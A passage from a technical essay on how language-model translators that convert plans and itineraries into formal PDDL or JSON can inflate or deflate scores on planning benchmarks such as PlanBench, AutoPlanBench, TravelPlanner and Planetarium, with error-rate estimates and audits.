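Changing the assumptions doesn't eliminate the gap. If the short plans averaged only four steps, the translator would lose 15% of plans at 30 steps. If the error rate on short plans were 3.7%, the top of the confidence interval, it would lose 13%. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that most of o1-preview's successes were on problems needing fewer than 28 steps. At an error rate of 0.27% per step, the translator would lose 5% of plans at 20 steps and 10% at 40, which is far too small an increase to produce that pattern.

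The assumption of a constant error rate is the weakest one, because models often copy long inputs less accurately than short ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave the long problems in PDDL and asked for answers in PDDL, whereas they gave the original 600 problems in English. GPT-4o-mini therefore mostly had to copy the long plans, so its error rate on English plans may not apply to them, though copying should usually be easier than translating.

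The appendix includes one of the long problems with o1-preview's answer, a list of 22 PDDL actions that needs no translation. The plan fails at the fourth action, which stacks block B on block C while E is still on top of C. This is only one example, but the mistake is clearly in the planning.

The October preprint also gives direct evidence that the translator could handle long plans. In it, Valmeekam and colleagues describe a system that sends o1-preview's failed plans back to it with feedback from a verifier, so that it can try again. This system solved 98.2% of the same 110 problems, which rules out a translator that always fails on long plans. The result doesn't show how often a long plan was translated correctly the first time, because each new attempt also gave the translator another chance.

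### Could GPT-4o-mini have repaired plans?

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, the translator, as a planner. With zero-shot prompts, it solved 53 of the 600 Blocksworld problems and none of the 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems, so it had little ability to fix o1-preview's plans by solving the problems itself.

If the translator repaired 8.8% of bad Blocksworld plans, the same rate at which it solved problems from scratch, and ruined no good plans, then o1-preview would have written about 586 good plans and the translator would have repaired one. Even if the translator repaired half of the bad plans, o1-preview would still have written about 574 good ones, and its score would be about two points too high.

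However, repairing a bad plan from o1-preview may be much easier than solving the problem from scratch, because the plan may be nearly right. GPT-4o-mini's own score may also understate its ability, since it had to follow the required format. The September paper does not include the translator's prompt, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o-mini could see the starting state and the goal, which it would need for many repairs.

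The evidence that the translator, GPT-4o-mini, did not repair faulty plans is strongest on Mystery Blocksworld, where it solved no problems itself and could not use common sense about blocks to spot a missing step. The 317 passes there are therefore roughly a lower bound on the number of good plans that o1-preview wrote. No earlier model had passed more than 26. We can learn little from the counts about how many good plans the translator ruined, but the main finding, that o1-preview did far better than its predecessors on obfuscated problems, does not depend on the translator's accuracy.

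This argument would not hold if an evaluator repeated the study with a stronger translator, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which can solve nearly all of these problems by itself. If such a translator repaired half of o1-preview's 283 failed Mystery Blocksworld plans, the count of correct plans would rise from 317 to about 458. A stronger translator would probably make fewer translation errors, but the evaluator could no longer assume that it plans too poorly to repair the plans it translates.

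### Empty plans and claims that no plan exists

Sometimes o1-preview answered that a problem had no solution. A PDDL plan can't express this, since even an empty plan means the goal already holds in the starting state.

When the model under test declares a solvable problem impossible, its answer is wrong, and the validator will fail it whether the translator returns an empty plan or nothing at all. But a translator that has been told to produce a plan may make one up. If the invented plan works, the model gets credit for its wrong answer.

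On the randomized version of Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible, or about 69 of 600. These answers contained no plan, so translation errors could not have caused the failures. If 69 of the 376 failures in the table were of this kind, the largest possible β would fall from 63% to 58%. This subtraction is approximate, because Valmeekam and colleagues label the 11.5% as coming from prompts with one worked example and the 376 failures as coming from prompts with none. Still, it shows how a breakdown of failures by type can tighten the bound.

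Unsolvable problems need different scoring because no plan can pass. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of these by taking ordinary Blocksworld problems and adding a goal that contradicted the others. In 27 cases, o1-preview stated that the problem was unsolvable, which they counted as correct. In 54, it wrote a full plan. In the other 19, it returned only a dot or a marker such as "[empty plan]", with no explanation. They counted these 19 as incorrect too, because an empty plan is the right answer only if the goal is already satisfied.

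The paper doesn't explain how the answers were sorted, but a translator could easily have erased the distinction between "No plan exists" and an empty plan. If it turned "No plan exists" into an empty plan, and the Python program removed the lone dot as a stray symbol, all 46 answers without a plan would look the same. An evaluator working from the formal output would then have to score o1-preview at either 46% or zero, although the original text supports 27%.

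## AutoPlanBench and TravelPlanner: benchmarks with a built-in translator

PlanBench normally uses rule-based translators, but AutoPlanBench and TravelPlanner have used a language model as the translator from the start. AutoPlanBench turns PDDL problems into English and the tested model's English answers back into PDDL. TravelPlanner turns written holiday itineraries into structured records that a program can check. Neither team reports how accurate its translator is, though the published scores rule out some kinds of error.

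### How AutoPlanBench translates an answer

The translator prompt from Stein and colleagues, which supplied several of the earlier examples, is part of AutoPlanBench. *AUTOPLANBENCH* (Stein, Fišer and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which has 12 domains. A 2025 version has 13 domains and five runs of the experiments.

AutoPlanBench first uses a language model to write an English phrase for each fact and action in the PDDL domain. A program assembles these phrases into a description of the problem, and the model under test answers in English. The translator converts the answer into PDDL actions, and a simulator built around VAL executes them.

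The translator's prompt pairs every action with its English phrase, so `(pick-up ?obj)` appears next to "pick up object {?ob} from the table". It also lists the objects in the problem and gives up to five worked examples, which the software samples from the domain's actions. The Logistics domain has six actions, so at least one has no example. The examples include sentences with extra words that a strict template would not match, such as "Once you are done, please stack object star_23 on top of object rain."

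The translator's prompt does not include the starting state or the goal, so the translator is unlikely to add steps that the plan left out. But without them, it has to guess which action an ambiguous phrase like "Pick up C" means.

The translator is instructed to choose a similar action when none matches, but it must keep the original name of any object in the answer that matches nothing on the list. A plan that uses a nonexistent block will therefore still fail.

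AutoPlanBench can also introduce errors into the question. In the Ferry domain, it described the ferry being at a location as the location being "at the ferry". With this description, GPT-4 solved 10% of the Ferry problems when it wrote a plan directly and 95% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Stein and colleagues note that the reasoning in the worked example had corrected the odd phrase. The bad English may therefore have caused some of the failures, though reasoning can also help for other reasons. Such an error would lower a score even if the translation of the answer were perfect.

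### Whole plans and single steps

In whole-plan mode, the model under test writes every step before the simulator runs any of them, so one wrong line can make the whole plan fail, as in the earlier calculations.

In step-by-step mode, the model writes one instruction, the translator converts it, and the simulator reports what happened before the model writes the next. If the action is illegal, the report includes the reason. This feedback describes the translated action, so it can expose a translation error. For example, if the model writes "Unstack C from A" and the translator outputs `(unstack A C)`, the model would read that it cannot unstack A from C and could rephrase the instruction.

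A mistranslated action can also be legal. If "Put down C" became `(stack C B)`, C would end up on B, but the feedback would show this and the model could move C again. The error would use up a few steps of the limit, which was 24 in the 2023 experiments.

The 2023 results give an idea of how much recovery matters. Besides the ordinary score, Stein and colleagues reported a stricter one that counts a step-by-step solution only if the simulator never rejected an action. Added up over the 12 domains, GPT-4's results without written reasoning were:

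| Mode and scoring | Solved, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Whole plan | 60 |
| Step by step, ordinary score | 138 |
| Step by step, no rejected actions | 56 |

In 82 of the 138 solved tasks, GPT-4 recovered from at least one rejected action. Some of those rejections came from its own planning mistakes and others may have come from translation errors, but the scores don't separate the two. The ordinary score is more useful to an evaluator concerned about translation errors, because a model can still get credit for a task after many of them. The strict score counts every rejected action against the model, even if the translator caused it.

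One result shows the translator working well. On Ferry, GPT-4 solved all 20 problems with no rejected actions when it reasoned before each step. Its solutions contained roughly 200 actions, so the translator converted about 200 lines without producing an illegal action. If errors are independent, the rate of such errors on Ferry is below about 1.5% per line, with 95% confidence. The rate could be higher in domains with more complicated sentences, such as Logistics.

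### English prompts against PDDL prompts

Stein and colleagues also tested whether models plan better from an English description or from the original PDDL. They used 260 tasks, 20 from each domain:

| Mode | English prompt | PDDL prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 100 solved | 106 solved |
| Step by step | 174 solved | 156 solved |

The comparison between English and PDDL prompts can't isolate the effect of the prompt language. With PDDL prompts, the model answered in PDDL, so the software skipped the translator and extracted the actions with a regular expression (a text pattern). The wording of the simulator's feedback also changed. The results therefore don't establish that the prompt language hardly matters for whole plans, or that English helps when a model chooses one action at a time.

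Errors by a fairly accurate translator could explain the whole-plan difference on their own. Suppose the prompt language made no difference, the model wrote 106 good plans either way, and the pattern extracted all of its PDDL plans correctly. The translator would then have to ruin six of the 106 English plans to produce the difference, a false negative rate of 5.7%. The shortest solutions in the 2023 problem set averaged about nine actions, so one damaging error in every 150 lines or so would be enough. At twice that error rate, English might be the better prompt for whole plans despite its lower score.

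The 18-task advantage for English in the step-by-step mode could come from the language of the prompt, the translator's leniency or the different feedback. A translation error does less harm in this mode because the model can try again, and a lenient translator might even help. If the model wrote "lift object_1 off object_2", the translator would probably choose `unstack`. In the PDDL condition, a model that wrote `(lift object_1 object_2)` would lose a turn because that action doesn't exist.

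Stein and colleagues could separate some of these effects with the outputs they already have. They could send the whole plans written in PDDL through the language-model translator and count how many verdicts change. They could also write a rule-based translator for English lines that exactly match the software's own phrases, which a program can reverse without a language model. Any disagreement between the two translators on those lines would be easy to check.

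Neither the 2025 paper and its appendices nor the front page of the code repository, minecraft-saar's *PDDL2NL / AutoPlanBench*, reports such a test or any other measure of translator accuracy. The front page does warn that the team has not tested whether other models, such as Llama, produce the required formats. The repository includes sample output files from one Blocksworld run. The software saves results for every problem, so anyone who repeats the experiments can compare the English lines with their translations.

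### Why five runs can repeat the same error

Researchers usually repeat an experiment to measure how much the results vary by chance. In AutoPlanBench, the variation across runs may reflect almost none of the translation errors.

Stein and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model picks the most probable next token and the same input usually produces the same output. They also cached responses to save money. When an input is repeated, the software retrieves the stored response instead of querying the model again.

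Caching mainly affects the translator. The model under test gets a different prompt for every problem and every planning method, but the translator's prompt changes only with the domain and the list of objects. The 2023 Blocksworld problems all have four blocks, which the software names `object_0` to `object_3`. If the model writes "put down object object_2" in ten of these problems, the translator should have to translate it only once, and that translation is then reused in all ten, whether it is right or wrong.

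The paper doesn't say whether the five runs shared a cache. If they did, and the cache ignored the random seed, the runs would have been identical, because the model under test would also have received the same prompts each time. Separate caches would do little to make the translator's errors independent, because at temperature 0 it would probably make the same mistake on the same sentence in every run.

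Suppose one mistranslated phrase causes 13 otherwise good plans out of 260 to fail, and the model under test uses that phrase in every run. Each run, and therefore the average, is then five percentage points too low. Error bars calculated from the runs would reflect variation in planning but not this error.

Besides reducing cost, caching translations makes the comparison between planning methods fairer. If two methods produce the same sentence for problems with the same objects, both get the same translation, so chance differences in translation can't favour one of them. However, a method that relies on a phrase the translator gets wrong will still lose more points.

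Caching and temperature 0 also make it harder for a model to recover from a faulty translation in step-by-step mode. If the model repeats its instruction word for word after an action fails, it gets the same translation, so it has to reword the instruction to have a chance of getting a better one.

### How TravelPlanner checks an itinerary

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a task with no PDDL. It contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, such as a three-day trip for one person from Oakland to Tucson on a budget of $1,400. The model under test has to choose flights, restaurants, attractions and lodging from a fixed database and write an itinerary.

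GPT-4-Turbo then converts the itinerary into JSON, a text format for labelled data. A day might look like this:

```
{"day": 1,
 "current_city": "from Oakland to Tucson",
 "transportation": "Flight Number: F0000001, from Oakland to Tucson",
 "breakfast": "-",
 "attraction": "-",
 "lunch": "-",
 "dinner": "Pizza Street, Tucson",
 "accommodation": "Sunny Studio, Tucson"}
```

Scripts check these records against two groups of constraints. The commonsense constraints include requirements that restaurants exist in the database and are in the right city. The hard constraints, such as the budget or a rule about pets, come from the traveller's request. The scripts take the place of the validator, and GPT-4-Turbo is the translator.

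Much of the translation should be copying, because Xie and colleagues give the model under test a sample itinerary with the same labels in the same order as the formal plan, and tell it to follow that format. They don't report how often GPT-4-Turbo copied an itinerary correctly. The human reference plans had to pass every check, but the published example is already in JSON, so checking it would test the scripts but not the translator.

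### Two instructions that can change the verdict

Parts of the extraction prompt only tidy the text, for example by deleting dollar signs. Two other instructions can change what a plan means.

The translator must make the current city agree with the destination in the transport details. It must also replace "non-specific information", such as eating at home or on the road, with a dash. Going by the published descriptions of the constraints, either instruction can hide a failure or create one:

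| What the itinerary states | What the translator might write | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Current city: from Oakland to Phoenix. Flight from Oakland to Tucson. Dinner in Tucson. | Current city: from Oakland to Tucson | Hides the fact that dinner was outside the stated city |
| Current city: from Oakland to Tucson. Flight to Phoenix, then a taxi to Tucson. Dinner in Tucson. | Current city: from Oakland to Phoenix | Makes dinner appear to be in the wrong city |
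| Dinner: a taco place near the hotel | Dinner: - | Removes a restaurant that isn't in the database |
| Accommodation: the same apartment as last night | Accommodation: - | Makes the lodging appear to be missing |

In the first row, the model under test contradicted itself, and the translator repaired the contradiction before the scripts could detect it. In the second row, the itinerary was consistent, but the translator picked the wrong leg of the journey.

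The dash is harder to interpret because it can be either correct or a mistake. On the last day of a trip, a traveller who leaves after breakfast doesn't need lunch, dinner or a bed, and the reference plans have dashes there. On a night away from home, a missing bed violates the Complete Information constraint. A dash could also break the rule on minimum stays, because a three-night booking with one dash looks like two nights. If the budget script adds up only the named entries, a dash would also make the trip look cheaper.

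Xie and colleagues discuss a plan for the Oakland request in which the traveler is still in Tucson on the third day, with dashes for dinner and accommodation. They conclude that the model failed to schedule either. They are probably right, but they show only the JSON, so the translator could also have replaced vague entries in the original plan with dashes. The plan would have failed anyway, because it never returns to Oakland.

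The pass rates for individual constraints put an upper limit on how many failures the translator could have caused. The best results came from GPT-4-Turbo when Xie and colleagues supplied all the travel information in advance. At every difficulty level, more than 99% of its plans passed the check for a reasonable route between cities, so errors in the current-city field could have made at most about 1% fail that check. At least 94.5% passed the Complete Information check, so wrongly inserted dashes could have made at most 5.5% fail it.

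The limits are much looser for names. Between 21% and 29% of plans failed the check that everything in them comes from the database. Such a failure could occur because the translator miscopied a restaurant's name or because the model under test made up the restaurant. High pass rates also don't rule out that the translator repaired faulty plans. The 99% pass rate for city routes could be partly due to the instruction telling the translator to make the cities agree.

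### An all-or-nothing score

TravelPlanner's main score is the final pass rate, the share of plans that satisfy every constraint. It is much stricter than scores that count each constraint separately. In the same experiment with GPT-4-Turbo, Xie and colleagues found that the plans satisfied 80.6% of all commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of plans satisfied all of them, and only 4.4% satisfied the hard constraints as well.

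Translation errors add up over the fields of an itinerary as they do over the steps of a PDDL plan. Apart from the day number, each day has seven fields, so a seven-day plan has 49. If errors are independent, the share of plans without any translation error is:

| Accuracy per field | 3 days (21 fields) | 5 days (35 fields) | 7 days (49 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81% | 70% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 84% | 78% |
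| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 95% |

At 99% accuracy, 39% of seven-day plans contain at least one translation error. If every such error broke a constraint, a model that planned 90% of these trips correctly would score 55%.

Many translation errors would be harmless. If the translator swapped lunch and dinner, or left out one of three museums, the plan would probably still pass. If half of all errors are harmless, a translator with 99% accuracy per field leaves 78% of valid seven-day plans valid. Some fields are also harder to translate than others. In the published seven-day reference plan, 10 of the 49 fields are dashes, which are easy to copy, while a single attraction field can list three places.

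These errors can't change the main finding of Xie and colleagues, that the models of early 2024 were poor at this task. If the translator had ruined 39% of good plans and repaired no bad ones, GPT-4-Turbo's true pass rate would have been about 7% instead of 4.4%. The translator would have had to ruin 91% of the good plans for the true rate to be 50%.

The translator's repairs matter more when scores are this low. When GPT-4-Turbo had to look up the travel information itself, it passed 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, or six plans. If the translator had repaired 1% of the bad plans, about ten more would have passed, more than doubling the score.

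### The public leaderboard and newer travel benchmarks

Other teams can submit results to OSU NLP Group's public *TravelPlanner Leaderboard*. In June 2024, its rules required teams to submit plans already in JSON. The rules defined every field but did not name a model for the conversion, so one team could use GPT-4-Turbo with the original prompt, another could use a newer translator, and a third could have its planning model write the JSON itself. These choices could account for part of the difference between two entries' scores. The rules banned several ways of tailoring a system to the benchmark, but choosing a better translator would not obviously have broken them.

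Newer travel benchmarks rely less on a single pass or fail. Some add graded scores, for example for how sensibly an itinerary times its meals. A seven-day trip has 21 meals, so misreading one changes such a score by at most about five points out of 100, while the same error could turn a pass into a fail under the final pass rate. If the translator misreads 1% of meals, the average score changes by at most about one point, regardless of trip length.

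## Experiments that test translators against a known correct answer

Researchers have tested language models as translators on tasks related to plan translation. They start with a text whose formal version they already know, give the text to a model, and check whether its output means the same thing. The o1 evaluation, AutoPlanBench and TravelPlanner do not report such a comparison for their own translators.

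### Action sequences from manuals and recipes

*GPT3-to-plan* (Olmo, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) used GPT-3 to extract the sequence of actions from instructions written for people. This test is one of the oldest of its kind and one of the closest to translating a plan. Valmeekam and colleagues cited the paper when they used GPT-4o-mini to translate o1-preview's plans.

The data were 154 texts from Windows help, 116 cooking tutorials and 150 wikiHow texts about homes and gardens. GPT-3 received two worked examples and had to translate a new text into actions such as `click(advanced)`, without a list of possible actions or objects to choose from.

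Olmo and colleagues scored the output with F1, which combines two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's actions that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the correct actions that the model found. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

They scored the names of the actions separately from their arguments. The table compares the largest version of GPT-3 with the best result from any system built specially for the task:

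| Texts | Names, GPT-3 | Names, best special system | Arguments, GPT-3 | Arguments, best special system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows help | 86.3 | 97.3 | 22.9 | 95.1 |
| Cooking | 58.1 | 89.2 | 29.6 | 76.3 |
| Home and garden | 43.4 | 82.6 | 22.3 | 77.0 |

Even the F1 score of 86.3 is worse than it looks, because F1 gives partial credit for a partly correct list of actions and a validator doesn't. Suppose a translator drops `(put-down C)` from the four-action plan for the three-block problem. The three remaining actions are correct, so precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86, but the plan fails because the hand is still holding C.

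Olmo and colleagues also wrote three short texts that mention actions out of order, for example by naming one click and then another that has to come before it. GPT-3 put the actions in a sensible order each time, though Olmo and colleagues call this anecdotal. The ability matters for free-text plans. A translator that works through an answer line by line, like AutoPlanBench's, can't move a step that the text mentions too late.

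These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 is far behind current models, and a translator in a planning evaluation usually has a list of the domain's actions and objects, which should help most with the arguments.

### How Planetarium compares two problems

Much of the later research studies a different translation task, in which a language model turns a description of a planning problem into PDDL and a conventional planner then finds the plan. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) surveys this work.

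Marking such a translation is difficult because the same problem can be written in many ways. Suppose the goal is to stack three blocks with A on B and B on C. One file might give the goal as `(on A B)` and `(on B C)`. Another might add that C is on the table, A is clear and the hand is empty. The two goals are equivalent because, with only three blocks, the extra facts must be true once the tower exists. A text comparison would still count them as different.

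Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, wrote an algorithm that recognises such cases. It takes a reference problem and a generated problem that share a domain, and works as follows:

1. It turns each problem into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact. Lines connect each fact to its objects and record their positions, so `(on A B)` differs from `(on B A)`.
2. It settles the easy cases. If the problems have different numbers of objects, or their starting states don't match, they are not equivalent. If the graphs already match completely, they are.
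3. Otherwise, it completes each goal by adding every fact that must be true in all the goal states that a plan could reach. In the tower example, this adds the three missing facts.
4. It looks for a one-to-one pairing of the objects that turns one completed graph into the other. The problems are equivalent if such a pairing exists.

Because of the last step, the names of the objects don't matter. Some descriptions, such as "make a tower of height 3", don't specify which objects to use. For these, the algorithm compares the starting states and the goals separately, so any choice of blocks counts as correct.

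Zuo and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under their definition of equivalence. However, the third step needs handwritten rules for each domain, and they wrote rules for only three: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and a simplified Floor Tile (robots paint tiles). The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and PDDL problems from these domains.

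### Well-formed output can still be wrong

Zuo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the descriptions and the domain file, without worked examples. They report three rates:

| Test | Share of GPT-4o's output |
|---|---|
| A PDDL parser can read it | 96.1% |
| A planner can solve it, and VAL accepts the plan | 94.4% |
| It is equivalent to the reference problem | 24.8% |

So about three quarters of the solvable problems did not match their descriptions. For example, if a translator writes the goal of the three-block problem as `(on B A)` instead of `(on A B)`, the file is still valid PDDL. A planner will find a plan that puts B on A, and VAL will confirm that the plan works.

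*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) also argues that, in formal translation generally, neither valid syntax nor success on a later task directly tests whether the meaning is right. Parsing shows only that a translated plan has the right form, and passing VAL doesn't show that the translation is faithful, because a plan repaired during translation also passes. A 99% parse rate therefore shows that few outputs failed to parse, but not how many were translated correctly.

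The 24.8% figure exaggerates how often GPT-4o got the meaning of the text wrong. Many versions of Blocksworld and Gripper on the internet declare a type for each object, but the versions in Planetarium don't. The models often added types anyway, and their scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the added types. A model translating a plan could make a similar mistake by using an action name from a more familiar version of the domain, such as `pickup` for `pick-up`, and the validator would reject the plan even if the translation was otherwise correct.

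The wording of a description also affects how hard it is to translate. Planetarium's abstract descriptions, which summarise a state ("all blocks are in a single tower"), are harder to translate than a list of facts. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) points out that people leave out what a reader can easily infer. Someone who describes picking up a block won't usually mention that the hand is no longer empty, so the translator has to supply that fact.

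Other early results were similar. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) drew a sample from more than 13,000 pairs of instructions and PDDL problems and found that most models struggled to produce fully correct PDDL.

### What has changed with newer models

The best models of 2026 do much better on Planetarium. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested three models on samples of about 60 problems. These are the shares of first attempts that were equivalent to the reference:

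| Model | No worked example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 98.3% |

The problems were fairly small, averaging about 18 facts across the domains where the equivalence check was available, while most of Planetarium's Blocksworld problems have more than 40. GPT-4.1-mini still scored low on them, so the sample was not simply easy.

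Rosa and colleagues focused mainly on cases where no reference is available. Their system accepts a translation if it parses, fits the domain, has a plan that VAL accepts, and passes a second language model's comparison with the description. If any check fails, the translating model gets the feedback and tries again, up to twice.

With GPT-4.1-mini and no worked example, the feedback raised the number of accepted Planetarium problems from 20 to 30 out of 60, but the number of correct ones only from 11 to 16. For three AutoPlanBench domains without an equivalence check, Rosa and colleagues counted translations that matched the reference exactly, ignoring object names and the order of the facts. The feedback raised the number accepted in these domains from 24 to 25 but lowered the number of matches from 40 to 34. Some revisions therefore replaced a translation that matched the reference with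 one that didn't.

The gap between accepted and matching translations is largest for PDDL 2.1, a version of the language with numbers and durations. Without a worked example, the system accepted 98.3% of GPT-5.5's final translations and 93.3% of Opus 4.7's, but only 6.7% and 25.0% matched the reference.

Most of those translations may still have been faithful, because exact matching is very strict. On Planetarium, 93.2% of GPT-5.5's final translations were equivalent to the reference, but only 81.4% matched it exactly. Other mismatches were real errors. In one case, GPT-4.1-mini left out the description's request for a plan that minimised how many times a rover recharged. The omission wouldn't change whether a plan passes or fails, but it would matter to an evaluator who scores plan quality.

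The second language model, which was also GPT-4.1-mini in the main experiments, missed that omission. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The model had rejected 8 of the 17 faithful translations and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. One rejection was based on the mistaken claim that a crate can't be clear while resting on another crate, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top of it. The sample is small, and a stronger model might do better, but an evaluator can't assume that a second model will catch the translator's errors.

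### Requests that have no translation

Sometimes the correct response is to return no translation. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested whether models do this when they should. They work at Filuta AI, which uses planning to test video games, and asked colleagues to write goals in ordinary language. More than half of the goals came from people who had never modelled anything in PDDL and had not seen the domain files.

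The 90 goals covered eight domains, four of them inspired by games. Half of the goals, such as "Eliminate bot b1," had a PDDL version, and the other half did not. For example, the domain for a shooting game had no way to express "jump ten times" or "Eliminate two bots within a 10 seconds time interval". The prompt told the models to explain the problem when they couldn't express a goal.

| Model | Correct | Wrote a goal when none was possible (of 45) | Wrote no goal when one was possible (of 45) |
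|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |

All six models scored above 92%, and the best got only three more goals right than the worst, which is too small a difference to rank them. The models all date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

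The most common error was writing a goal when none was possible, which accounted for 18 of roughly 33 errors across the six models. The models made this error on between 4% and 9% of the impossible goals. Balyo and colleagues call these errors false positives, but the term here describes the translation, not a validator's verdict.

A planning evaluation can have the same problem. Suppose a model answers the three-block problem with "Slide A out from under C, then put A on B." Blocksworld has no sliding action, so the plan should fail. A translator that always looks for an equivalent might write the four actions that move C to the table and then put A on B, which would repair the plan and let it pass.

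The prompt strongly affects this kind of error. With an earlier version, the models wrote many more impossible goals. Balyo and colleagues reduced the number by listing reasons why a goal might have no translation, such as a missing predicate or an ambiguous request. AutoPlanBench's prompt does the opposite by instructing the translator to choose a similar action where possible.

They also found that a long prompt hurt accuracy. At first they included the whole problem file, but the models did worse when the starting state had many facts, so they replaced the file with a list of objects. This is another reason, besides the risk of repair, to leave out the starting state when translating plans, although ambiguous phrases then become harder to translate.

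### Replacing a translator with the correct answer

Unlike these studies, *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much translation errors change a final score, for a system that carries out household tasks in a simulator. A language model first translates an instruction into conditions that must hold at the end. For example, "put the plate on the table" becomes `(on, plate, table)`. The system then explores the house, predicts the effects of possible actions and searches for a plan. The simulator judges success by the correct conditions, whatever the translator wrote.

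Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 tasks with the model's translations and again with the correct ones. They did this for a version built on GPT-4.1 models and for one that used a small model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned for the task:

| Translator | Translation accuracy | Success with its translations | Success with correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.0% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 89.1% | 80.2% | 84.8% |

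GPT-4.1-mini made 40 errors, but perfect translation raised success by only 2.0 percentage points, or 20 tasks. Xu and colleagues read the 40 errors and describe three types, without giving a count for each:

- **Harmless extra conditions.** For an instruction to go to the dishwasher and close it, the translator also required the agent to be near the dishwasher at the end. The system could still find a plan that completed the task.
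- **Harmful extra conditions.** For an instruction to grab two objects and make sure they are both inside a third, the translator required the agent to be holding them at the end as well. No plan can satisfy both conditions.
- **The wrong relation.** For "Move bag-514 so it sits on shoe_rack-512", the translator used the relation for a person sitting on something, instead of the one for an object resting on another.

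The harmless errors are one reason why 4% of translations were wrong but success fell by only two points. The other is that some of the mistranslated tasks would have failed anyway, because the system made a different mistake later. If $e$ is the share of translations with an error, $h$ the share of those errors that would spoil a success, and $s$ the success rate with correct translations, the loss is roughly

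$$e \times h \times s.$$

For GPT-4.1-mini, $0.04 \times h \times 0.82 = 0.02$, so $h$ is about 0.6. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, $h$ is about 0.5. Both estimates assume that the mistranslated tasks were no harder than the rest. If they were harder, a larger share of the errors was harmful.

The same errors would lower the success rate more in a better system. When Xu and colleagues also corrected the predicted effects of actions and removed the limit on search, success reached 100%. With $s = 1$, GPT-4.1-mini's errors would have lowered the success rate by about 2.4 points instead of 2.0. For the same reason, false negatives in a planning evaluation lower the strongest models' scores the most.

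The effect on a score isn't always smaller than the translator's error rate, though. TESS translates only one instruction per task, whereas translation errors in a plan add up over its steps.

### From problem descriptions to finished plans

All of these experiments except GPT3-to-plan tested translations of goals or whole problems. Translating a model's finished plan should be easier in some ways. The domain already defines the actions, so the translator only has to choose among them and fill in the objects. It doesn't have to write out a starting state or decide which facts belong in the goal. The second type of TESS error, confusing an intermediate step with the final state, can't occur in the same form because a plan is supposed to list the intermediate steps.

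But a plan can be much longer than a goal, and it can contain mistakes. The test descriptions in Planetarium and TESS were correct by construction, so there was nothing for the translator to repair. Such tests can show how often a translator adds errors to correct input, but not how often it repairs errors already there. Unfaithful translations can be much more common when the input is wrong. When Guo and colleagues translated students' proofs, the rate was about eleven times as high for incorrect steps as for correct ones.

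*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest modern experiment on finished plans. The experiment used PlanBench problems where the task is to judge whether a given plan is valid, so some of the plans contained mistakes. GPT-5 translated each problem and its plan into a formal model of the states and the moves between them, and a formula that is true if the goal is eventually reached. A program then checked whether the formula held.

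The program couldn't read 6.9% of GPT-5's translations. On the rest, its verdict was correct 95.9% of the time. The published figures are detailed enough to work out both error rates, since they imply that about 57.6% of the plans were valid:

| | Valid plans (57.6% of all) | Invalid plans (42.4% of all) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| Failed | 3.6% | 38.9% |
| Unparsed | 3.7% | 3.2% |

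If output that the program can't parse counts as a failure, the false negative rate is about 12.6% and the false positive rate is about 0.7%. An evaluator using this method would report that 50.6% of the plans were valid, seven percentage points below the true figure. About half of the false negatives come from unparsed output, which an evaluator can at least count.

An ordinary plan translator would probably have a lower false negative rate than this one. GPT-5 had to formalise the domain's rules, the starting state and the goal as well as the plan, and an error in any of them could change the verdict. Ramani and colleagues also ran it at a low reasoning setting.

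The low false positive rate is more encouraging, because GPT-5 had all the information it needed to repair a plan and the program still passed very few bad ones. But a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time when it judged the same plans without translating them, so it could have detected a bad plan and written a formal model that failed, without following the text closely. Ramani and colleagues found some formal models that passed the check but did not fully reflect the original plan.

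One reason to translate plans despite the 99.6% is that a direct judgement may be less reliable on longer tasks. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 household tasks. Translating the goal once and having a program check it gave the right result for 94% of the tasks. A language model asked after every action whether the task was complete got every answer right for only 67%. It answered about ten times per task, so 96% accuracy on each question could still lead to a result this low.

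## Audits of language-model extractors against human readers

People have rarely checked a plan translator's output against the original text, but several teams have done so for extractors, which do the same job with a simpler target, such as a letter, a number or a formula. Extractors can fail in the same ways, by missing the answer, returning one that the model later abandoned, or supplying one that the model never gave. They are also run on real responses, including wrong ones, whereas most of the tests with known PDDL answers started from correct descriptions.

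### A hundred extractions from LogicSkills

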